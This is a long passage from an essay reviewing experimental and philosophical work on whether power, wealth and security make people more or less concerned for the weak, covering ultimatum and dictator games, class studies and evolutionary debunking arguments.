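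The Au of Papua New Guinea are an exception. They bought only 1% of their calories but made fairly high offers, as they had in an earlier round of research. The researchers then added another New Guinea population, the Sursurunga, who were also more generous than their market involvement would predict. Markets are therefore not the only source of generosity. Fair-minded communities may also find it easier to trade, which would make generosity partly a cause of market involvement.

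Fear of punishment doesn't seem to explain the gifts. In another version of the game, a third player could pay to fine a stingy divider. If the rough-equality hypothesis were right, this threat should have raised offers, but average offers usually fell. The researchers did not settle on a reason. Perhaps people who expect someone else to enforce fairness feel less responsible for it themselves.

### Whether richer people care more

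Countries differ in much more than wealth, so it also helps to compare richer and poorer people within a single society. If the security hypothesis is right, richer people should find it easier to care about others. But they also depend less on other people's goodwill, so if kindness comes from needing others, they should be less kind.

In 2010 the psychologist Paul Piff and colleagues reported evidence for the second view. In one experiment, 115 people split ten points, which were worth money, with an anonymous partner. Those who ranked themselves lower on a ladder of social status gave away more. Piff and colleagues argued that people with few resources have to rely on one another and so become more attentive to others' needs. The finding attracted a lot of attention, partly because it suggested that privilege itself makes people selfish.

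Much larger samples gave the opposite result. In 2015 Martin Korndörfer and colleagues analysed eight datasets, most of them from representative surveys with thousands of respondents. Higher-class people were more likely to give to charity and gave a larger share of their income. They were also more likely to volunteer and to help in everyday ways, and in an economic game with 1,421 players they were more trusting and trustworthy toward a stranger. The size of the difference varied with the country and the definition of class, but the researchers never found that lower-class people were more generous. Two later studies that repeated Piff's experiment with larger samples also failed to find his result.

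Most of these data are people's own reports of their giving, and richer people might exaggerate more. A field experiment by James Andreoni and colleagues, published in 2021, avoided this problem by delivering letters to the wrong homes in a Dutch city. Richer households were more likely to pass the letters on. This doesn't prove that they cared more, because passing on a letter takes time and attention, and a household with money troubles may have less of both.

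Measures closer to moral concern show little difference. Kirkland and colleagues used the same kind of ladder as Piff and found that people who placed themselves higher on it had moral circles about the same size as everyone else's. Charitable giving is also an imperfect guide to concern for the weak, since many donations go to the donor's own church or university.

The evidence counts against the claim that wealth makes people selfish, and gives the security hypothesis modest support. It is much less informative about domination, because having more money or status than someone is different from being able to dominate them. A surgeon has more of both than a cleaner, but both need the police, their neighbours and the law, and neither can do as they like to the other.

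### Why patterns among countries can mislead

Data from related countries can easily suggest the wrong conclusion. Suppose four countries inherited their language, laws and religion from one parent country. All four are rich, and their people average 50 on the Moral Expansiveness Scale. Four others descend from a different parent, are poor and average 40. If the eight countries were independent, the chance that the four richest would also have the four highest averages by luck would be only 1 in 70. But if each country inherited both its wealth and its values, there are only two independent cases, and the chance that the richer one would also have the higher average is 1 in 2.

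To measure how serious this problem is, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, simulated pairs of national traits with no causal connection. A standard test should give a false positive about 5% of the time. The rate was 36% when countries' shared cultural ancestry strongly influenced both traits, and 77% when nearby countries strongly resembled each other on both.

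The real values that Inglehart and Welzel studied are as prone to this error as the imaginary ones. Shared ancestry accounts for about 80% of the differences between countries on the scale that runs from survival to self-expression values. Researchers tried to deal with the problem in only four of 50 highly cited articles on national values. When Claessens and colleagues used better methods to reanalyse 12 published correlations about values or economic development, six were no longer clearly different from zero. In their simulations, controlling for continent did nothing to correct for shared ancestry. Hruschka and Henrich's regional controls may therefore not be enough. Their strongest result, a coefficient of −0.75, might well survive a stricter test, but a weaker result might not.

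Now suppose the richer half of each of the eight countries scores 2 points lower than the poorer half. Rich people average 49 in the rich countries and 39 in the poor ones, while poor people average 51 and 41. A comparison between countries would suggest that wealth widens the moral circle, but a survey within any one country would suggest that wealth narrows it. Kirkland and colleagues' data contain a hint of such a reversal. People who saw a larger gap between rich and poor had narrower circles than others in their country, but countries where people on average saw a larger gap had, if anything, slightly wider ones.

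Finally, suppose that researchers ask people in all eight countries to give a day's pay to refugees, and that one in ten agrees everywhere. People in the rich countries would then score 10 points higher on the scale but be no more willing to give. A respondent can move a refugee into the inner circle without giving anything up, and in a country where it is embarrassing to seem callous, many will. Even questions about sacrifice don't fully solve this. In one of Crimston and colleagues' studies, participants with higher scores on the scale said they were more willing to die to save prisoners, chimpanzees or coral reefs, but the question was hypothetical.

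## Experiments on how people treat those with less power

Experimenters can change how much power one person has over another and keep everything else the same, which historians and survey researchers can't do. The simplest comparison is between the ultimatum game, where the recipient can refuse an offer and leave both players with nothing, and the dictator game, where the recipient can't refuse. If people are fair only to those who can hurt them, they should offer a decent share in the ultimatum game and nothing in the dictator game.

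### Fear of refusal

Koning (2011), in *An instrumental approach to deception in bargaining*, reports that proposers in ultimatum games typically offer 30% to 40% of the money, and that the most common offer is half. Recipients often refuse offers below 20%. *Cognitive process underlying ultimatum game* puts offers slightly higher, at 40% to 50%.

People give less in dictator games, where the recipient cannot refuse the split, than in ultimatum games, where the recipient can. Engel's *Dictator games* (2011) combined the results of more than a hundred experiments, in which dictators gave away 28% of the money on average. About 36% of them gave nothing, 17% gave half and 5% gave everything. Robert Forsythe and colleagues ran both games with similar students in 1994, and their dictators gave roughly half as much as their ultimatum proposers offered. Fear of refusal therefore explains a good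 deal of the fairness in ultimatum games, but most dictators still give something to a person who can do nothing to them.

This generosity depends heavily on the conditions of the experiment. In the 1990s Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues found that giving fell by about half when even the experimenters couldn't tell who had given what. In 2002 Todd Cherry and colleagues kept that anonymity and also made dictators earn the money first by answering test questions. About 95% of them gave nothing. Giving rose when Iris Bohnet and Bruno Frey let dictators see the recipients and hear a little about them. The average gift rose to 52% of the money, and about 40% of dictators gave away more than half.

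Powerful people can usually take as well as give, but in the standard game the worst a dictator can do is give nothing. In 2007 John List gave each player 5 dollars and gave the dictator another 5 to divide, and 71% of dictators gave something. When he also let dictators take up to 1 dollar from the recipient, only 35% gave anything, and when they could take all 5 dollars, only 10% did. Engel had found no clear effect of the option to take across experiments, but Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann re-analysed his data in 2014 and found that it substantially reduces giving. Some dictators apparently give to avoid choosing the meanest option available, so they give less when a meaner one is added.

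Some people choose to have less power than they could. When experimenters let proposers choose between the dictator game and the ultimatum game, most chose the ultimatum game, even though it let the recipient reject the offer and leave the proposer with nothing. A proposer who cared only about money would have chosen the dictator game.

### Reducing the power to refuse by degrees

In 1996 the psychologist Ramzi Suleiman published a version of the ultimatum game that varies how much money a refusal destroys. If the recipient refuses, the experimenter multiplies both players' shares by a number between 0 and 1, called delta. Suppose a proposer keeps 80 units and offers 20. With a delta of 0, refusal leaves both players with nothing, as in the ordinary game. With a delta of 0.9, it leaves them with 72 and 18, so the recipient can make the proposer lose only 8 units. With a delta of 1, refusal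 changes nothing, so the proposer alone decides the split, as in the dictator game.

A selfish proposer can stop worrying about refusal well before delta reaches 1. Suppose the recipient will refuse anything below 40 units. The proposer can offer 40 and keep 60, or offer nothing, be refused and keep 100 times delta. Offering nothing is better for the proposer if delta is above 0.6. With a delta of 0.9, the proposer keeps 90 units instead of 60.

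Suleiman found that offers tended to fall as delta rose. In *Social value orientations and the strategic use of fairness in ultimatum bargaining*, van Dijk, De Cremer and Handgraaf (2004) tested whether everyone lowers their offers or only some people do. Dutch students first made nine choices about points for themselves and a stranger. In one, they could give both people 500 points, take 560 and leave the stranger 300, or take 500 and leave the stranger 100. The researchers called the 89 students who usually chose equal shares "prosocial", and the 71 who usually chose to maximise their own points or their lead over the stranger "proself". All of them then divided 100 chips.

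| Students | Average offer if refusal destroys everything | Average offer if refusal destroys 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 48.4 | 44.8 |
| Proself | 45.8 | 31.7 |

Proself and prosocial students behaved almost identically when the recipient could destroy everything. When the recipient was weak, proself students offered 14 fewer chips, while the small drop among prosocial students could easily be due to chance. The proself students expected weak recipients to be much less satisfied with their offers and less likely to accept them.

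The rough-equality hypothesis therefore describes some people much better than others, and it is hard to tell which people it describes from how they treat their equals. But even the proself students weren't completely selfish. With a delta of 0.9, they offered almost 32 chips, although any offer above 10 left them worse off than offering nothing and being refused.

Ignorance can weaken a recipient in the same way. In another experiment, van Dijk and colleagues made each chip worth twice as much to the proposer as to the recipient, so splitting the money equally meant giving the recipient about 67 of the 100 chips. Proself students offered 58 chips if the recipient knew this, but only 43 if the recipient didn't. Prosocial students offered 59 if the recipient knew and 56 if not. Like the uninformed recipient, many beings that people have power over, such as infants and animals, can't tell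 what a fair share would be.

*Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders* reports that recipients who saw their position as weak were more likely to accept unfair offers. Weak recipients may also use deception instead of refusal. In Koning's experiments, recipients could lie to get a better offer, and more of them did so when refusing would achieve little.

### A little power or none at all

In *Less power or powerless?*, Handgraaf and colleagues (2008) found that offers fell as the balance of power shifted toward the proposer, as Suleiman had found, but rose again when recipients had no power at all. Recipients who could do slight damage got less than those who could do none. If restraint depended only on what the weak can do, powerless recipients should have received the lowest offers.

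Handgraaf and colleagues explain this by saying that proposers who face a weak opponent are still bargaining and treat the weakness as a reason to offer less, but when the other person is powerless, they stop bargaining and feel responsible for that person. The researchers found that this feeling of social responsibility accounted for the higher offers.

Recipients failed to predict how their helplessness would affect the other person, which the researchers call an empathy gap. They expected to get more when they had more power, and they were especially reluctant to have none. Someone with a nearly useless veto would therefore have kept it, even though giving it up would have brought a better offer.

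The result resembles Hume's distinction between justice, which we owe to those who can make us feel their resentment, and the gentle usage we owe to creatures that can't. Proposers seem to have switched from thinking about justice to thinking about gentleness when the recipient had no power at all. But Hume expected justice to protect people better than gentleness does, and in this experiment recipients with a little power fared worse than those with none. Hume's creatures also stood to lose what they already had, whereas a proposer who keeps everything takes nothing that the recipient owned. Recipients may still have been sensible to prefer some power, because a powerless person depends on the proposer feeling responsible and has no protection if that feeling fades or was never there.

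The result helps explain why a powerful agent might be cruel to a weak rival but kind to a helpless dependant. On this account, the Melians were in the worst position, because they were strong enough for Athens to treat them as opponents but too weak to make it hesitate.

Later work casts some doubt on how general the pattern is. Gordon and Puurtinen (2025), in *Fairness is What You Can Get Away With*, put 256 students in Finland into groups of four. In each round one student, the proposer, divided 100 points and had to give each of the other three at least 10. Those three could then contribute points to a common pot, and the more they contributed, the more likely the proposer was to lose everything they had kept. An equal division would have given the three recipients 75 points in total.

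| How hard it was to resist | Average offer to the three recipients | Kept by the proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.8 | 34.2 |
| Medium | 62.6 | 37.4 |
| Hard | 52.4 | 47.6 |
| Impossible | 51.2 | 48.8 |

Offers didn't rise when resistance became impossible. Proposers also reacted to the threat of resistance before anyone had carried it out. In the round before the players learned about the pot, average offers did not differ clearly between the conditions. In the next round, offers averaged 67 where resistance was easy and 49 where it was impossible.

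Two differences between the experiments could explain why their results disagree. Gordon and Puurtinen's proposers dealt with three people rather than one, and people may feel less responsible for each member of a group. The rules also guaranteed everyone 10 points, so nobody depended entirely on the proposer. But proposers still gave powerless recipients about 21 points more than the rules required. Both experiments contradict a strict rough-equality hypothesis, but only one supports the idea that people are especially kind to the helpless.

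Power may also change what people think is fair. When Gordon and Puurtinen asked proposers afterwards how much it would have been fair to keep, the average answer was 30 points where resistance was easy and 45 where it was impossible, though this difference could be due to chance. In other modified ultimatum games, players with more control over the decision, or with a better alternative to an agreement, kept more and thought it fairer to do so. Someone who becomes dominant may therefore start to exploit others without feeling that they have become less fair.

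### Generosity to outsiders and to the other player

Power can change how people bargain without making them less generous in general. In *Power and Fairness in a Generalized Ultimatum Game* (Ciampaglia, Lozano and Helbing, 2014), students in Zurich divided a chore instead of money. Each pair had to do 300 simple sums in total if they agreed on a split, and 600 if they didn't. In one condition, a recipient who refused to do 270 of the 300 sums would have to do 330 instead, so refusing meant more work for both players. In other conditions, the recipient was in a stronger position. Players worked online and were anonymous to both their partners and the researchers.

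Players' offers depended on who had the stronger position, but the amount they donated to the Red Cross did not. Ciampaglia and colleagues conclude that concern for others may stay the same as power changes. With only 98 completed games, they could have missed a moderate effect. Players can also give to the Red Cross and still bargain hard with each other, so stable donations don't mean the weaker player is protected.

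People with no say in a bargain tend to do badly. In 1998 Werner Güth and Eric van Damme added to the ultimatum game a third player who could neither make nor refuse an offer. Proposers gave this player very little, and recipients who could have refused on the third player's behalf hardly ever did. In a later experiment, two people negotiated freely over how much to give to a powerless third. They put fairness to each other ahead of fairness to the third person, giving only if both were willing to give the same amount, even when one of them had been much more generous when deciding alone.

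Stark's reading of Rawls faces this problem, in which two producers may divide everything before considering someone who cannot work. A generous person can help the powerless when acting alone, but may stop helping to avoid doing worse than a less generous partner. The moral concern of a group of powerful agents could then be closer to that of its least caring member than to the average.

### Whether feeling powerful reduces compassion

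In *Power, distress, and compassion*, van Kleef and colleagues (2008) had people tell each other face to face about experiences that had caused them suffering. Listeners who generally felt more powerful reported less distress and less compassion, even though they were just as good at recognising what the speaker felt. The researchers think these listeners were less interested in forming a relationship with the speaker, which fits the idea that people attend to those they need. But the study measured how powerful people felt and didn't change it, so people who care less about others may be more likely to feel powerful.

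In a set of studies from 2006, Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked some people to write about a time when they had power over someone, and others about a time when someone had power over them. Everyone then drew a capital E on their own forehead. A person who thinks about how others see them will usually draw the letter so that others can read it. A third of those who had written about having power drew it so that it was readable only from their own point of view, compared with 12% of the others. In another experiment, people made to feel powerful were worse than a control group at judging emotions from faces.

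Another of these experiments tested whether powerful people forget that others don't know what they know. Participants read about someone who had a terrible dinner at a restaurant recommended by a colleague, then sent the colleague a message calling it marvellous. Those who felt powerful were more likely to think that the colleague would notice the sarcasm. In 2016 the Many Labs 3 project, run by Charles Ebersole and colleagues, repeated this experiment with more than 3,000 people, most of them students at 20 universities, and found almost no effect. This makes the other experiments in the set less convincing, since they used similar methods and small samples, but it doesn't refute them. Marianne Schmid Mast and colleagues had also reported in 2009 that giving people power made them better at reading others.

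Even a reliable difference between powerful and powerless people could be hard to interpret. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, reviewed 399 studies of power and found that 64% compared high power with low power and had no neutral group. If people with power take others' perspectives less than people without it, power may reduce perspective-taking, or powerlessness may increase it. Only the first explanation would be a reason to worry about dominant agents. More than half of the studies without a neutral group still attributed their results to high power.

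In their experiments, Schaerer and colleagues found that people with high and low power were equally likely to treat others as objects, that is, as tools for reaching their own goals. They suggest that any unequal relationship encourages people to think about what they can get from each other. If so, the inequality may make both the strong and the weak care less about each other.

Remembering having had power is also very different from having it. In an article from the Rotterdam School of Management, the power researcher Marius van Dijke objects that such studies "do not manipulate actual power" but only how powerful people feel. In a 2015 study, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues gave people actual power by letting them decide how much they and their followers would earn. Leaders could enrich themselves by choosing options that reduced the group's total earnings, and they did this more often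 if they had more followers and more options to choose from. When other participants led groups over a longer period, those who had scored high on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. These results are better evidence that power corrupts than the experiments in which people drew letters on their foreheads.

Compassion doesn't always change behaviour. In a dictator game, 474 people each decided how to divide 10 euros between themselves and a recipient. Those who imagined the recipient's point of view felt more empathy, but they were no more likely to split the money equally. So even if power reduces compassion, we can't assume that it makes people treat the weak worse to the same degree.

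### Threat and scarcity

According to the security hypothesis, people made to feel threatened or poor should care less about outsiders. The best-known experiments on this have been hard to replicate. In a typical one, people write about their own death and then judge someone who criticises their country. Researchers in the 1990s reported that thinking about death made Americans more hostile to the critic. The Many Labs 4 project, led by Richard Klein, repeated one of these experiments with about 2,200 people in 21 laboratories and found little or no effect.

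Results on disease also conflict. Jason Faulkner and colleagues reported in 2004 that Canadian students who had just seen pictures about germs preferred immigrants from familiar countries more strongly than did students who had seen pictures about accidents. In 2018 Florian van Leeuwen and Michael Bang Petersen asked people in the United States and India how comfortable they would be in contact with various men. People were less comfortable with men who looked ill, but they showed no similar discomfort with men from another ethnic group. The 2018 result supports Hruschka and Henrich's doubts about disease as a cause of favouritism.

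A 2018 experiment by Jaime Napier and colleagues comes close to the case that matters most here. They asked Americans to imagine having a superpower, either being immune to physical harm or being able to fly. As the security hypothesis predicts, conservatives who imagined being invulnerable became more liberal on social issues. They did not become more liberal on economic issues, and liberals hardly changed. But the participants only reported opinions and didn't have to give anything up. They also imagined being safe from other people, not being able to do whatever they liked to other people.

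In 2019, Jan Häusser and colleagues tested whether hunger affects sharing in four studies with 795 people, using money in some games and food in others. Fasting made people hungrier and lowered their blood sugar, but it had no significant effect on how much they shared. Participants knew they could eat again soon, so the results are weak evidence about famine.

Long-term hardship may matter more than hardship lasting an afternoon. In 2014, Sebastian Prediger and colleagues compared herders in two neighbouring parts of Namibia, one where people had long lived with much poorer pasture. They let each herder pay a small sum to secretly destroy part of another person's money. Herders from the poorer land were nearly twice as likely to do it. The researchers couldn't assign people to land at random.

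Feeling rich doesn't always make people kinder. In an ultimatum game, experimenters led some participants to think of themselves as wealthy and others to think of themselves as poor. Those who felt wealthy tended to pursue their own interests, while those who felt poor tried to make the division fair. This is the opposite of what the security hypothesis predicts. Like the studies of remembered power, however, this experiment changed only how people saw themselves, and only for a few minutes. Studies using such brief manipulations have so far not shown consistently whether safety and wealth make people kinder.

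### Humans first

In these games the powerless recipient is another adult human. In *Humans First*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues ran six studies with 2,217 people to find out why most people prioritize humans over animals. People might favor humans for their more advanced mental capacities, or just for being human.

In the first study, 250 Americans read about mentally impaired humans and chimpanzees who were taking part in research on puzzles. The humans and chimpanzees had either lower mental capacities, with no self-awareness or ability to plan, or higher ones. Participants then chose which of two individuals to help in an emergency. A later study replaced the chimpanzees with imaginary extraterrestrials so the researchers could vary what was typical of the species.

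Most participants chose the human even when the other being had equal or greater mental capacity. Mental capacity still mattered to them, but more when they compared animals than when they compared humans. In earlier research that Caviola and colleagues describe, people were also more willing to harm animals than to harm humans who had lost all mental capacity.

These judgements don't match how much each individual can help or harm others. A human who can't plan or communicate has less to offer than a clever chimpanzee and is less able to resist, but most people would save the human. This is hard to explain if people care only about those who can help or harm them. A contractarian could reply that the human has relatives who would be angry, as Carruthers might say of a baby's parents. That could explain a rule against hurting impaired humans, but it explains less naturally whom people choose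 to save in an imaginary emergency, where no relatives appear and no one will hold the chooser to account.

The results are also a problem for the view that moral concern depends on a being's traits. If people cared about sentience or intelligence in any species, they should usually have favoured the more intelligent being. Instead, they seem to favour their own species, which protects weak humans but not weak animals. Many participants thought that members of other species should also put their own species first. Others thought that humans were worth more, so even a non-human should save the human.

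The preference for humans over animals may be partly learned. Matti Wilks and colleagues found in 2021 that children aged five to nine put humans above dogs much less often than adults did. Most of the children would save a hundred dogs rather than one person, while most adults would save the person. If people learn the preference from those around them, its strength could vary between societies and change over time.

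### Small sums and temporary power

The students in van Dijk and colleagues' experiment on weak recipients divided about 4 dollars, but larger sums can change the balance of power. Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran ultimatum games in north-east India in 2011 in which the largest sum equalled about 1,600 hours of work. People refused low offers less often as the sums grew, and hardly ever refused them when the sum was largest. A poor person can't afford to turn down a fifth of a year's pay, however unfair the offer, so a recipient with a full veto may have almost no power in practice. Experiments with small sums probably exaggerate how well the right to refuse protects people.

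Laboratory dictators also have much less power than real ones. The experimenter sets the rules, usually watches what happens and can stop the game. Anonymity removes some of this supervision, and giving falls when it does. But even the harshest dictators know that the recipient will be fine, because the recipient can go home afterwards and a university ethics committee has made sure that nothing very bad can happen to them.

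Gordon and Puurtinen's game was also too short to show how years of power affect people. Its 20 rounds took less than an hour, and offers stayed about the same throughout. A slave owner had decades to get used to power and to teach his children that he deserved it. Long acquaintance could also make powerful people fonder of those who depend on them, as it often does with pets.

Experimenters assign power at random so they can measure its effects, but outside the laboratory people compete for it. The proself students treated strong recipients almost as well as the prosocial students did, but they treated weak recipients worse. If people like the proself students are more likely to seek and gain power, the weak will usually face harsher rulers than randomly chosen volunteers would be.

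## Whether a contingent origin undermines moral concern

Suppose the security hypothesis is right about the past, and people came to care about foreigners, prisoners and pigs because they were safe and rich enough to do so. A sceptic might say that learning this leaves us with no good reason to believe such beings have moral claims on us. The sceptic needs a debunking argument to reach that conclusion.

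### From a cause to a doubt

Applied to concern for the weak, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People believe that the weak have moral claims because they live in safety and comfort.
2. Safety and comfort would have led them to believe this whether or not it was true.
3. They have no independent reason to believe it.
4. They are therefore not justified in believing it.

The history of abolition only partly supports the first premise, because the Dutch were rich and safe for a long time without objecting much to slavery. The second premise raises harder philosophical questions. Every belief has a cause, including true beliefs. Most of us believe that 7 + 5 = 12 because a teacher told us so, and we don't stop believing it when we realize this. Rejecting a belief merely because it has a cause, or because the cause is embarrassing, is the genetic fallacy.

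A debunking argument avoids the genetic fallacy if what caused the belief has nothing to do with whether it is true. Someone who reads the time from a stopped clock may happen to be right, but they should look for another clock once they learn that it has stopped. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, points out that such a discovery removes the justification for a belief without showing that the belief is false.

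A cause can also weaken the support for a belief without destroying it. Suppose we start out thinking it as likely as not that the weak have moral claims. If 90% of comfortable people would believe in these claims whether or not they were real, a comfortable person's belief tells us nothing, and the probability stays at 50%. If 90% would believe in real claims but only 60% in unreal ones, the belief raises the probability to 60%. (It is hard to apply this test to basic moral truths, which may hold in every possible situation or in none.)

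Safety may also help people find the truth. Astronomy flourished in societies rich enough to free some people from farm work, but that is no reason to doubt that Jupiter has moons. In Buchanan and Powell's theory, safety plays a similar role by removing the fear that kept people from thinking clearly about outsiders. If they are right, the second premise is false.

Cofnas (2020) defends something close to the second premise in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*. He is answering the philosopher Michael Huemer, who thinks societies around the world have moved toward liberal values because people have come to see that those values are correct. Cofnas argues instead that many people adopt liberal values out of self-interest, and that prosperous societies suppress violence and make it easier to empathise with others. He thinks empathy evolved for reasons unconnected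 with moral truth, so basing a belief on it gives the belief no additional support.

The disagreement is therefore about what people do once they are safe. If they examine their beliefs and notice inconsistencies, they are like the astronomers. If they only feel more sympathy, we need some reason to think sympathy is a guide to the truth.

### Street's dilemma and Joyce's pill

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) uses evolution to argue against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes. She starts from the claim that natural selection has greatly, though indirectly, influenced human values. Selection gave our ancestors basic tendencies, such as feeling that a threat to their offspring demanded a response, and these tendencies shaped the judgements people make today. If humans had evolved more like lions,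 men might feel that they ought to kill other men's children, and the children's mothers might not resent them for it.

Realists have to explain how this influence relates to the independent truths they believe in. Street argues that if there is no relation, we are like people who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck. A realist could answer that careful reasoning corrects our errors. Street replies that we can only assess one value judgement by relying on others, and if all of them come from the same unreliable source, the judgements we use to make corrections are unreliable too.

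The realist can instead say that selection favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths. Street calls this the tracking account and argues that it is poor science. Noticing a predator obviously helps an animal to survive, but it is much less obvious how noticing a moral truth does. She prefers the adaptive link account, on which parents who felt that they should care for their children did so, and left more descendants as a result. This explains the feeling without mentioning moral truth.

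One of Street's examples is the widespread tendency to treat outsiders worse just because they are outsiders. The adaptive link account explains this tendency easily, because favouring one's own group directed help to relatives and to people likely to return it. A defender of the tracking account can hardly say that the tendency evolved because outsiders matter less, since many people now reject that idea. Street's evolutionary evidence therefore explains contempt for outsiders much better than concern for them. Buchanan and Powell's inclusivist anomaly, concern for beings who cannot repay it, is among the things it explains least well.

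Street says that a similar dilemma could arise from another cause, but only if the cause is so extensive that treating it as a distortion would lead to general scepticism, and only if scientists can explain its effects without mentioning moral truth. Safety seems to fail the first condition. It may explain why people came to care about pigs, but people thought that pain was bad long before they were safe. Someone who set aside every belief that safety had produced could still use this older belief, and the principle that we should treat similar cases alike, to conclude that a pig's pain matters.

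Street would say that natural selection influenced the older beliefs too. But her argument then casts doubt on all moral beliefs, including those about people's duties to their own children and any right of the strong to rule, so it gives us no special reason to doubt concern for the weak.

Some realists defend the tracking account, and Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to it fail. Others say that evolution could have given us true moral beliefs without tracking moral truth. If pain really is bad, and avoiding it also helps animals survive, selection would have led us to the true belief that pain is bad because that belief aids survival. Critics object that this assumes pain is bad, which is the belief in question. Defenders answer that nobody can show that their eyesight is reliable without relying on their senses, yet most of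 us don't conclude that we know nothing about the world.

The philosopher Richard Joyce reaches a more sceptical conclusion in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). He imagines you discovering that someone has given you a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. Napoleon did lose, but once you know about the pill you should suspend judgement until you find other evidence. Joyce thinks evolution has done something similar by making us think in moral terms at all, because people who felt bound by obligations cooperated better. Street gives up realism because she thinks it absurd to suppose that all our value judgements are unjustified, whereas Joyce is willing to accept that our moral beliefs are unjustified unless we can find independent support for them.

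The pill is a clear example partly because you could go to a library and read about Waterloo. Independent evidence is much harder to identify in ethics, where people seem able to check their moral beliefs only against other moral beliefs and the facts.

### Nietzsche's invention of the weak

Friedrich Nietzsche, by contrast, thought that the weak themselves had invented concern for the weak. In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), he described ancient aristocrats who called themselves "good", meaning noble, strong and happy, and called common people "bad", meaning little more than inferior. The people they dominated could not fight back, so they took revenge by changing the standard. Led by priests, they called the aristocrats "evil" and themselves "good", and described their inability to retaliate as forgiveness. Nietzsche compared them to lambs that resent the birds of prey that carry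 them off, and decide that whoever is least like a bird of prey must be good.

Nietzsche thought that people with neither safety nor power invented concern for the weak, which reverses the idea that such concern is a product of dominance. He called this invention the slave revolt in morality, and thought it had succeeded so completely through Christianity that Europeans no longer noticed it.

Both accounts could still be true of different stages. The weak could have invented the idea, and the strong could have adopted it once they were secure enough to do so. British abolition seems to fit this pattern. Many of its leading supporters were Dissenters, whom the law formally barred from many public offices until 1828. They drew on the Christian teaching that Nietzsche despised, and the British navy, the strongest in the world, later enforced the ban on the slave trade.

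Nietzsche thought that security makes people milder. Later in the *Genealogy* he wrote that creditors become more humane as they grow richer, and that communities punish offenders less harshly as they grow stronger. He imagined a society so powerful that it had the luxury of letting those who harmed it go unpunished, as if they were parasites it could easily support. This closely resembles Buchanan and Powell's "luxury good", except that Nietzsche's society spares offenders because they are too unimportant to bother with, which isn't moral concern. If he is right, security alone produces only a careless mercy, and the strong have to learn from the weak that the weak have claims.

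Nietzsche offers little historical evidence for the slave revolt beyond word origins, such as the connection between the German words for "bad" and "plain". Some powerful people also seem to have developed concern for the weak in another way. In the third century BC the Indian emperor Ashoka put up inscriptions expressing remorse for the people who had died when he conquered Kalinga. In the same text he reminds the forest peoples that he can still punish them, so he felt remorse without giving up his power.

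Nietzsche didn't think a shameful origin was enough to refute a morality. In *The Gay Science* he wrote that even if a morality had grown out of an error, the question of its value would still be open. He objected to moral concern for the weak mainly for its effects, because he thought it held back the strongest and most creative people.

Even if the weak believed in their own claims because it suited them, as a sceptic might argue from his history, that isn't enough to discredit the belief. A man whose employer refuses to pay him has an interest in thinking that workers deserve their wages, and his interest may be what makes him notice a real injustice. Two witnesses with opposite biases who tell the same story are convincing only if neither got it from the other. The secure strong and the resentful weak would not meet this condition if both came to accept the same claims, because when we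 combine the two accounts, the strong got the claims from the weak.

### Whether impartial benevolence escapes

In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) accept that evolutionary explanations debunk many moral beliefs but think that one important principle, universal benevolence, survives. It holds that one individual's good matters no more, from the point of view of the universe, than anyone else's. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick defended this principle but couldn't show that it was more rational than egoism, the view that people have reason to pursue only their own good.

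De Lazari-Radek and Singer use evolution to decide between self-interest and impartial concern. Selection easily explains why people favour themselves and their families, but it should have worked against impartial concern for strangers. They think that selection gave humans a general ability to reason because reasoning was useful, and that people can also use this ability to discover moral truths that bring no advantage. On this view, concern for the helpless is more credible because biologists struggle to explain it by selection.

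The philosopher Roger Crisp objected that selection wouldn't produce egoism either, because it would lead people to care about their relatives as well as themselves. Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, accept this but reply that looking after oneself usually helps a person leave descendants, while making sacrifices for strangers seldom does. They call their argument "persuasive but not decisive".

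Crisp has since moved closer to them. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2025), which revisits their paper of the same title, he imagines visiting two planets. People on one throw away good things for no reason, and people on the other give up their own good for others without caring who benefits. He finds it easier to doubt the rationality of the first group. But he also thinks philosophers should suspend judgement when equally competent colleagues disagree with them, so he doesn't regard the question as settled.

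Kahane's objection is more serious. The principle of universal benevolence requires us to count everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what is good for anyone. To apply it to a prisoner in pain, we also have to believe that pain is bad. Few beliefs are easier to explain by evolution, since animals that enjoyed being injured would have left few descendants. If an evolutionary origin is enough to debunk a belief, we lose our reason for thinking that the prisoner's pain matters, and we can no longer use universal benevolence to decide what to do about it.

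De Lazari-Radek and Singer could say that we can see on reflection that pain is bad, whatever caused us to think so. But parents could say the same of their belief that they should put their own children first. The argument therefore either debunks the belief that pain is bad as well or fails to debunk partiality. Kahane thinks utilitarians should defend universal benevolence in some other way, and he doesn't conclude that it is false.

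Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues that belief in universal benevolence is also vulnerable to debunking. Cofnas proposes a natural process that could have produced the belief, and thinks that a merely possible explanation is enough to debunk it, because we then no longer need moral truths to explain why people hold it. Such a low standard would debunk almost every moral belief, including the belief that the strong may take what they want.

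Even if natural selection didn't produce universal benevolence, material comfort might have. De Lazari-Radek and Singer say that we can rely on an intuition only if neither evolution nor any other process unconnected with truth plausibly explains it. They also cite support for benevolence in Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Buddhist and Hindu thought, much of which comes from times of poverty and war. This suggests that comfort isn't its only source. Crisp replies that these traditions usually base benevolence on social roles and reciprocity, and are far from treating everyone's good as equal. The Chinese philosopher Mozi, who lived at a time of frequent war, may be a better example because he taught people to care impartially about other families and states. Even he argued for this partly by saying that everyone would benefit.

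### Beliefs that suit the strong

We can also apply a debunking argument to the belief that the weak don't count. Slave owners had a reason to believe this whether or not it was true, and people who are about to eat meat are less willing to include animals in their moral circle. Natural selection and self-interest both explain why the strong would think little of outsiders they could exploit.

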